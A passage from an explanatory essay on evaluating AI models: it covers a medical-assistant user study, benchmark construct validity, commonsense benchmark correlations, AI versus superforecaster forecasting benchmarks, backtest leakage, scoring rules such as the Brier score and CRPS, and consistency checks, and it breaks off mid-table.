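In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised experiment with 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant read a medical scenario, such as a student's sudden and severe headache, and imagined having the problem at home. They chose one of five courses of action, from staying home to calling an ambulance, and listed the medical conditions that led them to that choice. Three doctors had agreed on the best course of action for each of ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

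Three groups could consult a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

When the models worked alone, their answers included at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. When participants used the models, the models' messages included one in 66% to 73% of cases, depending on the model, but the participants' final answers included one in fewer than 34.5%. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the participants using the models. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. Participants using them did so less than 44.2% of the time, which was not significantly different from the control group.

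Communication failed in both directions. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with a message that left out important details, and only seven of those users added symptoms later. One participant withheld information on purpose to test the model. The models suggested an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were correct. Participants could not reliably pick out the correct ones. Of the conditions in their final answers, 39% were correct, hardly better than the models' suggestions. Two users who described very similar symptoms of a brain haemorrhage got opposite advice, one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

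Part of the last drop may come from the scoring. An answer counts as correct if it includes any relevant condition, which favours longer lists, and participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average. The scoring could explain why people using a model did worse than the control group only if they also wrote shorter lists.

### What failed to predict the failures

The researchers then checked whether cheaper tests would have revealed the problem beforehand. They selected 236 questions about the conditions in their scenarios from MedQA, a benchmark of medical exam questions. The models usually reached the human pass mark of about 60%. But in several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions for a scenario while fewer than 20% of its users got the scenario right. Across scenarios, exam scores and users' results were largely uncorrelated.

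Simulated patients did not predict real participants' results well either. A language model playing the patient did better than real participants, choosing the right course of action 57.3% of the time and naming a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. It was also too consistent, with all ten simulated patients choosing correctly or all ten choosing wrongly in 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario. The simulated results for naming conditions had no relationship with the real ones.

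The contrast with InteractiveBench probably comes from what the simulated person has to do. In InteractiveBench, the assistant sees what the person sees, so the person doesn't have to work out which facts to report. A patient has to work that out and then decide which suggestion to believe. A shop owner asking about a second branch is more like the patient, because the model has no information about the first branch's losses unless the owner mentions them.

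The study covered only three models and ten scenarios, so the lack of correlation mostly shows that exam scores did not predict which scenarios users would find hard. Three models are too few to show whether a model with better exam scores helps people more.

The study's other major limitation is its age. The researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, and the models they tested are now far behind the best. Newer models may ask better questions and give clearer advice. Bean, Payne and colleagues expected later models to do better on medical benchmarks but were unsure whether real users would benefit. No one seems to have published a replication with newer models and members of the public.

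How much a model's knowledge helps depends on who is asking, and some groups of users do benefit. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial of 68 medical students in which those with access to a language model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, against 32.4% for those without. In one of the cases, the figures were 85.3% and zero. Medical students may know better which details matter and which suggestions are plausible, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to show that this is the reason.

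### Succeeding without understanding, and the reverse

An evaluator can also let an agent act first and then ask what it has learned. Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) did this in *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?*, using a method named Task-to-Quiz. Agents carried out 224 tasks in 30 text-based games, moving between rooms, opening containers and collecting objects. They then answered 1,967 questions about the same games, such as where an object was, which rooms connected, and which key fitted which lock. The software that generated the games supplied the correct answers.

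GPT-5.1 completed 69% of the tasks but answered only 50% of the questions correctly. Qwen3-32B, a much smaller model, completed 34% of the tasks and answered 59% of the questions correctly. DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.6 fell between them on both measures, so ranking the models by correct answers reverses their ranking by task success, except that DeepSeek stays ahead of GLM on both.

The reversal may partly be an artefact, because the answer key depends on what each agent has explored. If an agent never tried to open a box, it couldn't have learned that the box was locked, so the method marks a question about the lock as unanswerable for that agent. This sensibly avoids penalising agents for things they had no chance to see, but it also gives an agent that explores little a different quiz, which may be easier if the agent readily admits that it doesn't know. The scores therefore can't establish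 that Qwen understood the games better.

The results by question type are more informative. GPT-5.1 answered 63% of questions about locations correctly but only 36% of those about hidden properties, such as whether something was locked. An agent can see where objects are when it enters a room, but it has to try things out to discover their hidden properties. Liu and colleagues suggest that agents learn to finish tasks in as few steps as possible and so find out little that the tasks don't require. This fits Nayebi's theoretical point that, to succeed, an agent has to draw only the distinctions its tasks test.

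In *GroundAct*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found a related weakness in 15 language models acting in text-based environments. The models succeeded 85% to 96% of the time when the instructions fully specified what to do, but only 29% to 53% of the time when the action was possible only under conditions that the instructions didn't mention. An exam question resembles the first case, since it normally supplies the facts needed to answer it. In practice, much of a task may consist of discovering conditions that the instructions leave out.

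### What a score is evidence for

Psychologists faced a similar problem long before AI, because nobody can observe intelligence or personality directly. They ask whether a test has construct validity, meaning that it measures what it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) applies the idea to language models and lists several kinds of evidence for construct validity. A test of business judgement should cover all the important parts of the subject, including rent, staffing and marketing. Its scores should agree with scores on other tests of business judgement and differ from scores on tests of something else. They should also predict later performance, which is called predictive validity.

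How well a test predicts performance is a separate question from what it measures. An astronomy quiz might predict the quality of a model's business advice quite well, simply because the most capable models are good at both, but it doesn't measure business judgement. A test can also measure medical knowledge accurately and still predict little about how well a model will help patients, if the real difficulty is getting them to describe their symptoms.

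To see how much evidence benchmark designers provide, Bean, Kearns and colleagues reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at major conferences between 2018 and 2024. A language model did some of the screening, and 29 experts made the final selection and assessed the papers.

Most of the papers (78%) defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but nearly half of these definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Exact matching against an answer key was by far the most common scoring method, used at least partly in 81% of the benchmarks. Only 53% of the papers gave any evidence of construct validity. 31% compared their benchmark with a more realistic setting, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

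Reusing convenient material can introduce faults that are hard to see. The review gives the example of questions from a mathematics exam that bans calculators. The examiners choose easy numbers, so a model's score is a poor guide to its arithmetic with larger numbers.

The review is strong evidence that designers often don't check what their tests measure. It does not show that the tests measure the wrong thing, because an undocumented benchmark can still be good. Pairs of experts who assessed the same paper agreed only moderately, and the review's coverage ends before the newer agent benchmarks. Finding out whether scores predict anything requires comparing them with performance elsewhere.

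### Do commonsense scores predict anything else?

Gevers and Daelemans (2026) made such a comparison for commonsense reasoning in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*. They tested 23 models on four popular commonsense benchmarks, on revised versions of those benchmarks, and on eight other tasks that should need common sense. The other tasks included tracking a character's false beliefs, recognising an indirect request, and judging whether a sequence of physical events is possible.

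Benchmark scores predicted performance on only some of these tasks. Models with higher scores tended to do better on tasks about false beliefs and physical events, and on one measure of sarcasm. For indirect requests and three other tasks, no positive correlation remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. For implicature, or understanding what a speaker suggests without saying it, several correlations were negative.

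This makes the benchmarks poor guides for choosing a model. A model's rank on a commonsense benchmark differed from its rank on one of the other tasks by six places on average. If the two rankings were unrelated, the expected difference among 23 models would be about 7.7 places.

Better-made questions didn't improve the benchmarks' predictions. Three of the revised benchmarks ranked the models much as the originals had. The fourth, a paraphrased version of WinoGrande, changed the ranking but was worse at predicting performance on false beliefs, with a correlation of 0.35 compared with 0.88 for the original. Fixing faulty questions is worthwhile, but it improves a test's predictions only if the faults were making them less accurate.

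The benchmarks' labels were not much of a guide to which tasks they would predict, either. Overall, tests of social and physical common sense correlated slightly less strongly with tasks of the same kind than with tasks of the other kind.

These results probably understate the true relationships, because several of the tasks are very small. The smallest has 31 items, so a score of 50% has a standard error of 9 points. Noise of this kind weakens correlations according to the formula

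observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

where reliability is the share of the variation in scores that is not noise. With reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, a true correlation of 0.8 would appear as 0.54.

The study is limited evidence about acting for two other reasons. All 23 models are openly available and from older families, the largest with 72 billion parameters, so none is close to today's best. The "downstream" tasks are themselves multiple-choice questions, so the study tests whether skill at one kind of question predicts skill at another, which should be easier than predicting how well a model acts.

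### The case for a general factor

There is a good case on the other side. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on most others, which suggests that a common ability lies behind the scores. The simplest version of this idea writes the score of model i on test j as

score = mⱼ + bⱼgᵢ + uᵢⱼ

Here mⱼ reflects how easy the test is, gᵢ is the model's general ability, and bⱼ is how strongly the test depends on that ability. The last term, uᵢⱼ, covers everything specific to this model on this test, including luck. If the general part is large, even a quiz on an unrelated subject helps predict how well a model will act.

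Gevers and Daelemans's own data support this. Their four original commonsense benchmarks correlate with one another at about 0.92 on average. If every pair had exactly that correlation, a single factor would account for 94% of the variation in the models' rankings. A control test of algebra, logic and college mathematics also predicted performance on false beliefs, though the two share little obvious content.

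After Gevers and Daelemans adjusted for model size, model family and scores on the control tests, no correlation between a commonsense benchmark and another task remained statistically significant. With 23 models, the adjusted analysis could easily miss a real correlation. But the lack of significant correlations is also what one would expect if the benchmarks mostly measured general ability.

The commonsense scores did add some information, however. In another analysis, the researchers tried to predict the results of a model family they had left out. With only model size and the control tests, their predictions for false beliefs were worse than guessing the average. Adding the commonsense scores let them explain 48% of the variation in accuracy. For physical events, it raised the share explained from 4% to 45%.

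InteractiveBench allows a rough check on whether skill at answering questions carries over to acting. Across the eight models tested on both versions, the rank correlation between static and interactive scores is about 0.78. In 22 of the 28 pairs of models, the model with the higher static score also scored higher as an assistant in the interactive version. The order reversed in five pairs, and one pair tied on the static test.

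Eight models are too few for a precise estimate. The ordinary correlation, which uses scores instead of ranks, is only 0.53, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.28 to 0.90. Leaving out Claude Opus 4.8, whose static score is unusually low, raises the correlation to 0.89.

A general factor can also come partly from the testing method. The four commonsense benchmarks are all multiple-choice tests that score a model by the probability it gives to each option. A model that suits this format will do well on all of them, and the correlation will look like shared ability. That would help explain why scores on the four benchmarks correlate so closely with one another but predict several of the other tasks so badly. It can't be the whole explanation, because those tasks use a similar format.

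### How high correlations coexist with gaps and reversals

The correlation between models' answering and acting scores doesn't measure the size of the gap between them. If every model scored 30 points lower when acting, the correlation would still be 1. Being the best of 20 models at answering questions about retail may be good evidence that a model is among the best at running a shop, but even the best may run shops badly. The model that leads both versions of InteractiveBench still fails 58% of the interactive tasks.

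Reversals have a different cause. A correlation depends on how widely the models differ in general ability, and a study that includes very weak and very strong models will produce a high one. Suppose general ability varies across all models with a standard deviation of 15 points, and each test adds specific variation of 5 points. The correlation between the two tests is

15² / (15² + 5²) = 0.90

Now compare only the leading models, whose general ability varies by 4 points. The specific variation is as large as before, so the correlation falls to

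4² / (4² + 5²) = 0.39

If the scores follow a normal distribution, two models picked at random rank in opposite orders on the two tests about 14% of the time in the first case and 37% of the time in the second. Only the choice of models differs between the cases. Someone can rely on a question-answering score to choose between an old small model and a current large one, but it helps much less with the more common problem of choosing between two current leaders.

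The reversals on InteractiveBench fit this account fairly well. Three of the five are between Claude Opus 5 and models that score within four tasks of it on the interactive test. The other two involve Opus 4.8, which trails Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna by 14 or 15 questions on the static version but beats them by 9 or 10 tasks on the interactive one. These two look more like a real difference in what the models are good at, but each version was run only once, so luck could still explain them.

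Close competitors are also hard to separate with acting tests. Opus 5 completes 33.3% of the interactive tasks and GPT-5.5 completes 30.0%. If the results were independent, it would take more than 1,500 tasks for a difference of that size to be twice its standard error. Comparing the models task by task on the same tasks could reduce that number, but probably not to 120. When scores are this close, an evaluator may do better to compare how harmful the models' failures are than to compare their scores.

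## Scoring predictions against what happened

A live forecasting test uses questions that nobody can answer yet, unlike exams and simulated tasks, where someone already knows the answers. The forecaster states a probability, and the evaluator records it with the date. Once the outcome is known, the evaluator scores the probability, usually with the Brier score.

Much of the work is in writing questions whose answers leave little room for argument. "Will the second branch's accounts for 2027 show a profit after rent and wages?" is easier to settle than "Will the second branch succeed?" The evaluator has to decide the wording, the closing date and the source of the answer before any forecasts come in, and has to score every question, including the ones a forecaster would rather skip.

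A long record of forecasts also shows calibration, meaning whether events forecast at 10% happen about 10% of the time. Calibration alone is a poor goal. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) gives the example of a conclave in which any of 100 cardinals could become pope. A forecaster who gives each cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated but useless. Another gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to each of the rest. One of the five front-runners wins, which is 20% rather than 10%, so this forecaster looks badly calibrated even though the forecast is more useful. The Brier score, on which lower is better, correctly ranks the second forecaster (0.0085) ahead of the first (0.0099).

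### Language models against expert forecasters

ForecastBench, a leading live test, has two kinds of question. Market questions come from platforms such as Metaculus and Polymarket, where people have already bet on or estimated the answer. Software fills in templates to write dataset questions, such as whether a share price will be higher on a given date. The test compares AI forecasts with those of superforecasters, people with a record of unusual accuracy.

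In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that it could no longer statistically distinguish several AI systems from superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, had a one-sided p-value of 0.41, which means that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the one observed would occur by chance 41% of the time. The p-values for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were 0.14 to 0.16. An earlier post by the institute, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, had projected parity in November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027.

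The comparison is indirect because the thirty-nine superforecasters answered one set of questions in July 2024, and the newest AI systems have answered none of them. To compare forecasters who answered different market questions, the institute subtracts the market's own Brier score from each forecaster's. In August, a pseudonymous analyst recalculated the results from public data in *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026). By then, 57 of the superforecasters' market questions and 521 of their dataset questions had resolved. On the market questions, their Brier score was 0.083 and the market's was 0.100, so their adjusted score was −0.017 (95% confidence interval −0.035 to −0.002). Cassi's system, on later questions, scored −0.022 (−0.040 to −0.006). Lower scores are better, but the difference of 0.005 is much smaller than either margin of error.

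Good Judgment, a firm that sells superforecasters' work, objected in *Not So Fast* (2026) that the benchmark compares improving machines with two-year-old forecasts from people who worked largely alone and hardly updated their predictions. The firm has an obvious interest, but the objection is fair. The institute also lists the age of the human data as a caveat, and it planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026.

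Metaculus avoids the problem by recruiting ten professional forecasters, or "Pros", for each tournament. In spring 2026, 173 bots forecast 297 questions, and the Pros forecast 99 of them without the bots seeing their answers. Metaculus combined the forecasts of ten leading bots, chosen for their performance on the other questions, and compared them with the Pros' combined forecasts using a logarithmic score. The bot team scored −1.25 points per question, with a 95% interval of −4.87 to 2.37. On a yes-or-no question, that is roughly the difference between the bots giving the right answer 79% and the Pros giving it 80%. A year earlier, over 93 questions, the bot team scored −20.03, or roughly 65% against 80%.

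*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a score of −0.26 for the following season, with a two-sided p-value of 0.935. The implied standard error is about 3.2 points, so the 95% margin is roughly 6 points in either direction. The summer gap is smaller than the spring gap but less precisely estimated.

In two quite different designs, therefore, the best AI systems were about level with top human forecasters on clearly worded questions that resolve soon. Combining forecasts probably helps the bots. When forecasters were ranked individually in the summer tournament, four of the ten Pros beat every bot. Bots have placed higher elsewhere. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported in August that AI agents held five of the top ten places in the summer Metaculus Cup, though de Neufville works with a company that makes such agents.

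### What the market price contributes

ForecastBench gives forecasters a recent market price for each market question, so a forecaster can copy that price instead of making its own prediction. Dominus calculated that copying would score 70.9 on the benchmark's index, where always answering 50% scores about 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. That score is the baseline for judging the superforecasters' 75.6 and Cassi's 76.6.

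ForecastBench also runs some models itself, both with and without the market price. These models lack the search tools and extra software that the leading entries use. They scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so the price helped them far more than anything they worked out themselves. They would have scored higher still by submitting the price unchanged.

Dominus tested 527 entries and found that 442 were significantly less accurate than the market. None was significantly more accurate after correcting for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters were significantly more accurate without that correction, which counts in their favour because other people had singled them out before Dominus ran the tests.

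It is hard to tell from scores which systems copy market prices. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* quotes the institute's finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its prompts. Newer systems may copy too, or they may reach similar numbers by analyzing the same news. Paleka and colleagues suggest giving every forecaster the price and scoring only the improvement on it, which the adjusted market score effectively does.

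Nobody runs a prediction market on whether a particular shop's second branch will make money, so the owner's adviser has no market price to start from. The runs without a price are closer to that situation, although the models in them are weaker than the best ones.

### Backtests and information from the future

Waiting to see whether predictions come true is slow, so researchers often use backtests, in which a model predicts past events as if they hadn't happened yet. Researchers can score a backtest the same day, but information from after the simulated prediction date can get into the test in several ways.

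The choice of question can give away the answer. Suppose an evaluator in 2025 finds an old question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100 and keeps it because its answer is now available. The Queen would have turned 100 in 2026, so the only answer that could be known by 2025 was "no". Paleka and colleagues found this kind of flaw in at least 3.8% of the questions in a dataset by Halawi and colleagues, and at least 10% in one by Tao and colleagues. Evaluators can avoid it by keeping only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the evaluation.

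Questions written afterwards from news reports have a different bias, because newspapers mostly cover things that happened. One question in a dataset by Dai and colleagues asks whether someone will find a body in a rubbish bin on a particular block of a Detroit street, which nobody would have asked beforehand. Weak classifiers got more than 80% of such questions right by exploiting shortcuts in how the questions were built. Adding altered versions with the opposite answer partly fixes this, but the questions remain strangely specific, so it is safer to use questions that people asked at the time.

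Search engines also leak later information, even with a date limit. Websites update pages without changing the publication date, and today's ranking software reflects what later became important. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" with results restricted to before 2020, they got pages about American politics, although the date only became strongly associated with politics in January 2021. An archive of pages saved at the time solves the problem of later edits. Solving the ranking problem requires an old ranking system or one that only matches words, and either may find worse material.

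The last route is the model's training data. Developers publish a cutoff date as a guide for users, but the data can include some later material. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing only on events after the model's release, or at least leaving a few months' gap after the stated cutoff.

### How much did the leak help?

A common check for leaked training data compares a model's scores on events before and after its training cutoff. If the model does much better on the earlier events, the evaluator suspects memorisation. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this check can suggest memorisation where there is none. They tested five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so the models could not have memorised the outcomes. When they split these questions into an earlier and a later half, four of the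 five models still did significantly better on the earlier half. The models had fresher background knowledge about that period, which is legitimate but produces the same pattern in the scores as a leak.

Zhang and Stadie also prove that no amount of backtest data alone can separate the two explanations. The error on questions before the cutoff equals honest error minus the help from leaks, and the evaluator observes only the difference. An observed Brier score of 0.10 could come from an honest error of 0.10 with no leak, or from an honest error of 0.20 with a leak that lowers it by 0.10.

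Even a slight leak can improve a forecast's score a lot. Suppose an honest forecast would have been 40% and the event happened, for a Brier score of 0.36. If a vague memory of later news moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the score falls to 0.09, which removes three-quarters of the error. In general, moving a forecast a fraction w of the way to the truth removes a share w(2 − w) of the error, so moving it only 30% of the way removes 51%.

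Separating the explanations takes outside information, such as the exact cutoff date. Background knowledge should fade gradually, while memorised outcomes stop at the cutoff, so a sudden jump in error there is evidence of a leak. But the jump only measures leakage close to that date.

Another option is to compare the audited model with a clean model, one that can't have seen any of the outcomes. Suppose the audited model's Brier score is 0.12 on events before its cutoff and 0.18 on events after it, a rise of 0.06. If the clean model's score rises by 0.04 between the same two sets of events, the remaining 0.02 is the estimated leak, and the audited model's corrected score is 0.14. This works only if fresh background knowledge helps both models equally. If the clean model is too weak to use that knowledge, the leak will look bigger than it is.

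Zhang and Stadie tested their methods on pairs of models in which they had planted leaks, and found the leaks. On leading models, they detected one leak at a cutoff and no significant leak in five models that would have looked suspicious under the usual check. Their methods could still have missed small leaks. Backtests are therefore usable with care, but they are weaker evidence than live tests for claims that AI matches human experts. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of such claims, describes one system that scored 0.108 against the superforecasters' 0.111 in a backtest. The system's live test covered 64 markets, which its developers acknowledged were too few to distinguish its performance from the market consensus.

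### Many questions, few independent events

A thousand questions can contain much less information than the number suggests, because one event may decide many of them. If the scores on any two questions have a correlation of ρ, then n questions are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of just 0.05, 500 questions are worth about 19, and 5,000 are worth about 20.

A test with a hundred questions about AI benchmarks would largely measure one thing, whether forecasters expect AI to progress fast enough. Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress year after year. In summer 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics that year, and AI solved one.

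When the outcomes of questions are correlated, forecasters can also get ahead by gambling. Suppose every question in a test depends on an election with even odds. An honest forecaster says 50% throughout and gets a Brier score of 0.25. A gambler who picks a winner and answers every question with certainty gets either a perfect 0 or the worst possible 1. The gambler's average is 0.5, much worse than the honest forecaster's, but the gambler still wins half the time. On a leaderboard with 20 gamblers, one of them will almost certainly be at the top.

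Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods, each with a new starting date. Over ten independent elections, the gambler beats the honest forecaster only with two or fewer wrong guesses, which happens about 5% of the time. Evaluators can also calculate margins of error by treating each group of related questions as a single unit. The intervals above for ForecastBench and Metaculus treat questions as independent, so they are probably somewhat too narrow. The superforecasters' results are especially vulnerable to this error because all their forecasts come from the same round.

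### Slow answers and tidy questions

ForecastBench has questions with horizons of up to ten years, but Good Judgment points out that most of those answered so far are short-term. Scoring the long-term questions early would be worse than waiting. Suppose many questions ask whether something will happen within ten years, and each event has a 30% chance of happening, spread evenly over the decade. After two years, 6% of the questions have been answered, all with "yes". On these, the correct forecast of 30% gets a Brier score of 0.49, which is worse than the 0.01 for a forecast of 90%. By the end of the decade, when every question has an answer, the scores are 0.21 and 0.57. An evaluator should therefore wait until a question's closing date to score it, even if the answer arrives early.

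Evaluators can shorten the wait by scoring predictions about nearer milestones. For the second branch, a forecaster could predict customer numbers in the first month and takings in the first quarter, and evaluators could check both before they know the second year's profit. They can also report accuracy separately for each horizon and see how fast it falls as the horizon lengthens. Neither method shows that a model good at predicting next month is good at predicting the next decade.

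Evaluators also prefer questions with clear answers, because wrongly recorded outcomes distort scores. Paleka and colleagues report that resolving questions automatically can produce wrong answers 1% to 5% of the time. If 3% of the recorded outcomes are wrong, a forecaster who is rightly 99.9% sure gets a better logarithmic score by saying 97%. But questions with clear answers are an unrepresentative sample of what happens in the world. Of the 6,402 ForecastBench questions that Paleka and colleagues tabulated, 3,220 came from one database of armed conflicts. Polymarket's users favour sports and cryptocurrency.

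A shop owner may most want to know something that isn't in any database, such as whether the assistant manager is ready to run a branch alone. An evaluator can substitute facts that can be checked later, such as whether the manager is still in the job after a year and whether stock losses stay below 2%, but these capture at best part of the question. Good Judgment adds that deciding which questions to ask is a skill no forecasting benchmark measures, and suggests in *Not So Fast* that real decision-makers should nominate the questions. Doing that and scoring each topic separately seems the best available remedy for skewed topics. It doesn't help with questions about what would follow from a decision, which need counterfactual checks.

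The yes-or-no format is easier to change. Metaculus already asks for numbers and multiple-choice answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute planned to add questions about ranges of values in autumn 2026.

### Scoring a range of possible values

Someone planning stock for a new branch needs a forecast of how much it might sell, but a single number is a poor summary of an uncertain quantity. The ball in the earlier example is equally likely to roll left or right, and here it ends at −1 or +1. A model that predicts 0 is always wrong by 1, so its mean squared error is 1. A model that picks −1 or +1 at random is right half the time and wrong by 2 the other half, so its mean squared error is (0 + 4)/2 = 2. The model that predicts 0 therefore gets the better score, even though the ball never ends there.

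The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, takes a whole distribution instead of a single number:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1[x ≥ y])² dx

F(x) is the predicted probability that the result will be x or less, y is the actual result, and 1[x ≥ y] equals 1 when x is at least y and 0 otherwise. For each x, the expression inside the integral is the Brier score for the question "Will the result be x or less?" The CRPS adds up these scores over all x, and a lower total is better.

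The correct forecast for the ball gives half the probability to each side, so F is 0.5 everywhere between −1 and +1. Whichever way the ball goes, the forecast is off by 0.5 along a stretch of length 2, so its CRPS is 2 × 0.5² = 0.5. For a forecast of a single value, the CRPS is the distance from the result. Predicting 0 always gives 1. Predicting +1 gives 0 or 2, which averages 1, and so does predicting −1. The two-sided forecast therefore has the best score, and predicting 0, where the ball cannot end up, does no better on average than predicting one of the sides.

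*OPENESTIMATE* (Renda, Ross and Andreas) uses this score to test language models on numbers that are already fixed but hard to look up. Its 178 quantities are averages for groups selected by randomly chosen conditions from large public datasets on health, wages and company finance. One example is the average weight of American adults who have diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. Nobody is likely to have published that figure, so a model has to reason from related knowledge. The model answers with a probability distribution, which the evaluator can score immediately.

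For comparison, the researchers estimated the average from five random records from the relevant group. Most of the models had average errors at least as large as this method's. OpenAI's o4-mini came closer than the five-record estimate on 74% of the health questions, 51% of the finance questions and 37% of the wage questions. Against an estimate from 30 records, its share fell to 38% for health and 9% for wages but stayed at 51% for finance. Company funding probably varies so much that a sample of 30 companies gives little more information about the average than a sample of five, so a model's guess is most useful where data are least informative.

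The guesses were more useful when combined with data. Starting with o4-mini's distribution and updating it with five records beat using the records alone about 70% of the time in all three subjects. The models' confidence was a good sign of accuracy in health but not reliably so in wages or finance, and the models tended to overestimate.

OpenEstimate avoids the wait for outcomes and the problem of later news, although some of its answers may have leaked into training data. The models it tested are now old, so its results are weak evidence about the best current ones. It also tests only knowledge of the present, such as the average wage of shop staff in a given town, and not predictions of how things will change.

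### Video with more than one correct future

The ball problem arises in every frame that a video model predicts. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) puts mean squared error across pixels on a logarithmic scale, with higher scores for smaller errors, so it ranks predictions of any one clip exactly as squared error does. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small patches of two images for brightness, contrast and pattern. This is closer to how people see, but SSIM still compares the prediction with the one future that the camera recorded. *WORLDJEN* (Inbasekar, Rom and Shlomovits, 2026) notes that a model can do well on both measures with blurry images that are close in pixel values, and that neither measure can detect faulty physics.

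Fréchet video distance (FVD) doesn't need a matching recording. A neural network turns each clip into a list of numbers describing its appearance and motion, and the evaluator compares the average and spread of these numbers between a set of generated clips and a set of real ones. A model that produces sharp videos of balls rolling both ways can therefore score well. Inbasekar and colleagues, who are promoting their own benchmark as a replacement, object that FVD gives more weight to realistic texture than to plausible physics. By definition, FVD also doesn't measure whether each clip follows from the action taken. If a model always shows the ball going left after a push to the right, and right after a push to the left, the set of clips as a whole is unchanged. Its FVD is then the same as a correct model's, although anyone who planned with it would push the wrong way every time.

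A more suitable test scores something measurable in the scene, such as where the ball ends up. An evaluator can run the model 100 times from the same starting frame and action, use tracking software to find the ball's final position in each rollout, and calculate the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) by comparing those positions with the real one. Scoring only the rollout closest to the real video is a common shortcut, but it is much less informative. In 100 rollouts, a model that wrongly gives "left" an 80% chance will almost always produce at least one where the ball rolls right, so it scores as well as a model with the correct odds.

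The CRPS scores one quantity at a time, so it can miss mistakes about how quantities move together. For example, two balls joined by a rod must roll in the same direction, and left and right may be equally likely. A model that picks each ball's direction independently, with even odds, gets the best possible average score for each ball, but in half of its rollouts the balls roll in opposite directions. The evaluator has to score the pair jointly or check separately that the balls stay joined.

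### Where the method works best

Hurricane forecasting suits this kind of evaluation unusually well. In June 2025, the US National Hurricane Center and Google DeepMind announced a partnership to test DeepMind's AI model on live storms. The model predicted storms' paths very accurately in the 2025 Atlantic season.

The center issues a new forecast every six hours during a storm and looks up to five days ahead, so each forecast can be checked within a week. Evaluators agree on what to measure, mainly the distance between the predicted and actual positions of the storm's center. Rival models forecast the same storms at the same time, which makes comparing them much fairer than comparing superforecasters in 2024 with AI systems in 2026.

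Forty forecasts of one storm are far from forty independent tests, and even a whole Atlantic season is a fairly small sample, with only about 14 named storms on average. Distance error also scores only a single predicted track. If a storm is equally likely to pass east or west of an island, a predicted track straight over the island has the same expected error as either real possibility, but the people living there would prepare very differently for a direct hit.

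An evaluator can compare a forecast of a hurricane's path directly with the outcome, because the forecast may lead people to evacuate but doesn't change the path. A forecast that a business's second branch will fail can affect the outcome, since a bank that reads it may refuse the loan and cause the failure.

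## Consistency and transfer tests that do not wait for an outcome

An evaluator can catch some errors before the outcome is known. Suppose an adviser gives a second branch a 50% chance of making a profit in its first year and, when asked separately, a 60% chance of not making one. The two chances should add up to 100%, so at least one must be wrong. In a consistency test, the evaluator looks for such conflicts. In a transfer test, the evaluator gives a model a new task that depends on the same facts about the world as a task the model already does well. A model that has learned those facts should need little help with the new task.

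### How a bettor profits from inconsistent forecasts

The probabilities of an event and its negation must add up to 1, but the adviser's add up to 1.1. Suppose the adviser will trade at its own probabilities. It pays 50p for a ticket worth £1 if the branch makes a profit, and 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it doesn't. A bettor sells it both tickets for £1.10. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the bettor hands over £1 and keeps 10p whatever happens.

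*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measures a forecaster's inconsistency by the profit a bettor could guarantee by betting against its answers. A language model writes sets of logically linked questions, and the forecaster answers each one separately. Ten rules specify how the answers must relate. For example, rewording a question must not change its probability. Under the conditional rule, a forecaster that gives a 60% chance that the branch opens on time, and a 50% chance that it makes a profit if it does, must give a 30% chance that both happen.

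Their bettor trades in a market where prices move with each trade. Moving a probability from q to p earns log(p/q) if the event happens and log((1 − p)/(1 − q)) if it doesn't. In the example, the bettor does best by moving the two probabilities to about 45% and 55%, which add up to 1. If the branch makes a profit, the bettor loses 0.107 on the first question and gains 0.117 on the second. If it doesn't, the bettor gains 0.096 on the first and loses 0.086 on the second. Either way, the bettor gains about 0.01 in total, and Paleka and colleagues count a gain of 0.01 or more as a failed check.

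The logarithms give more weight to errors near 0% and 100%. Forecasts of 89% and 1% for an event and its negation also miss a total of 100% by 10 percentage points, but they allow a guaranteed profit more than five times as large.

### Whether consistent forecasters are more accurate

The researchers tested eight language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with different prompts. The questions were about events after the models' training data ended, but the answers were already available. A positive correlation in the table means forecasters with fewer inconsistencies tended to have better Brier scores.

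| Rule | Correlation, questions from forecasting platforms | Correlation, questions written from news |
|---|---|---|
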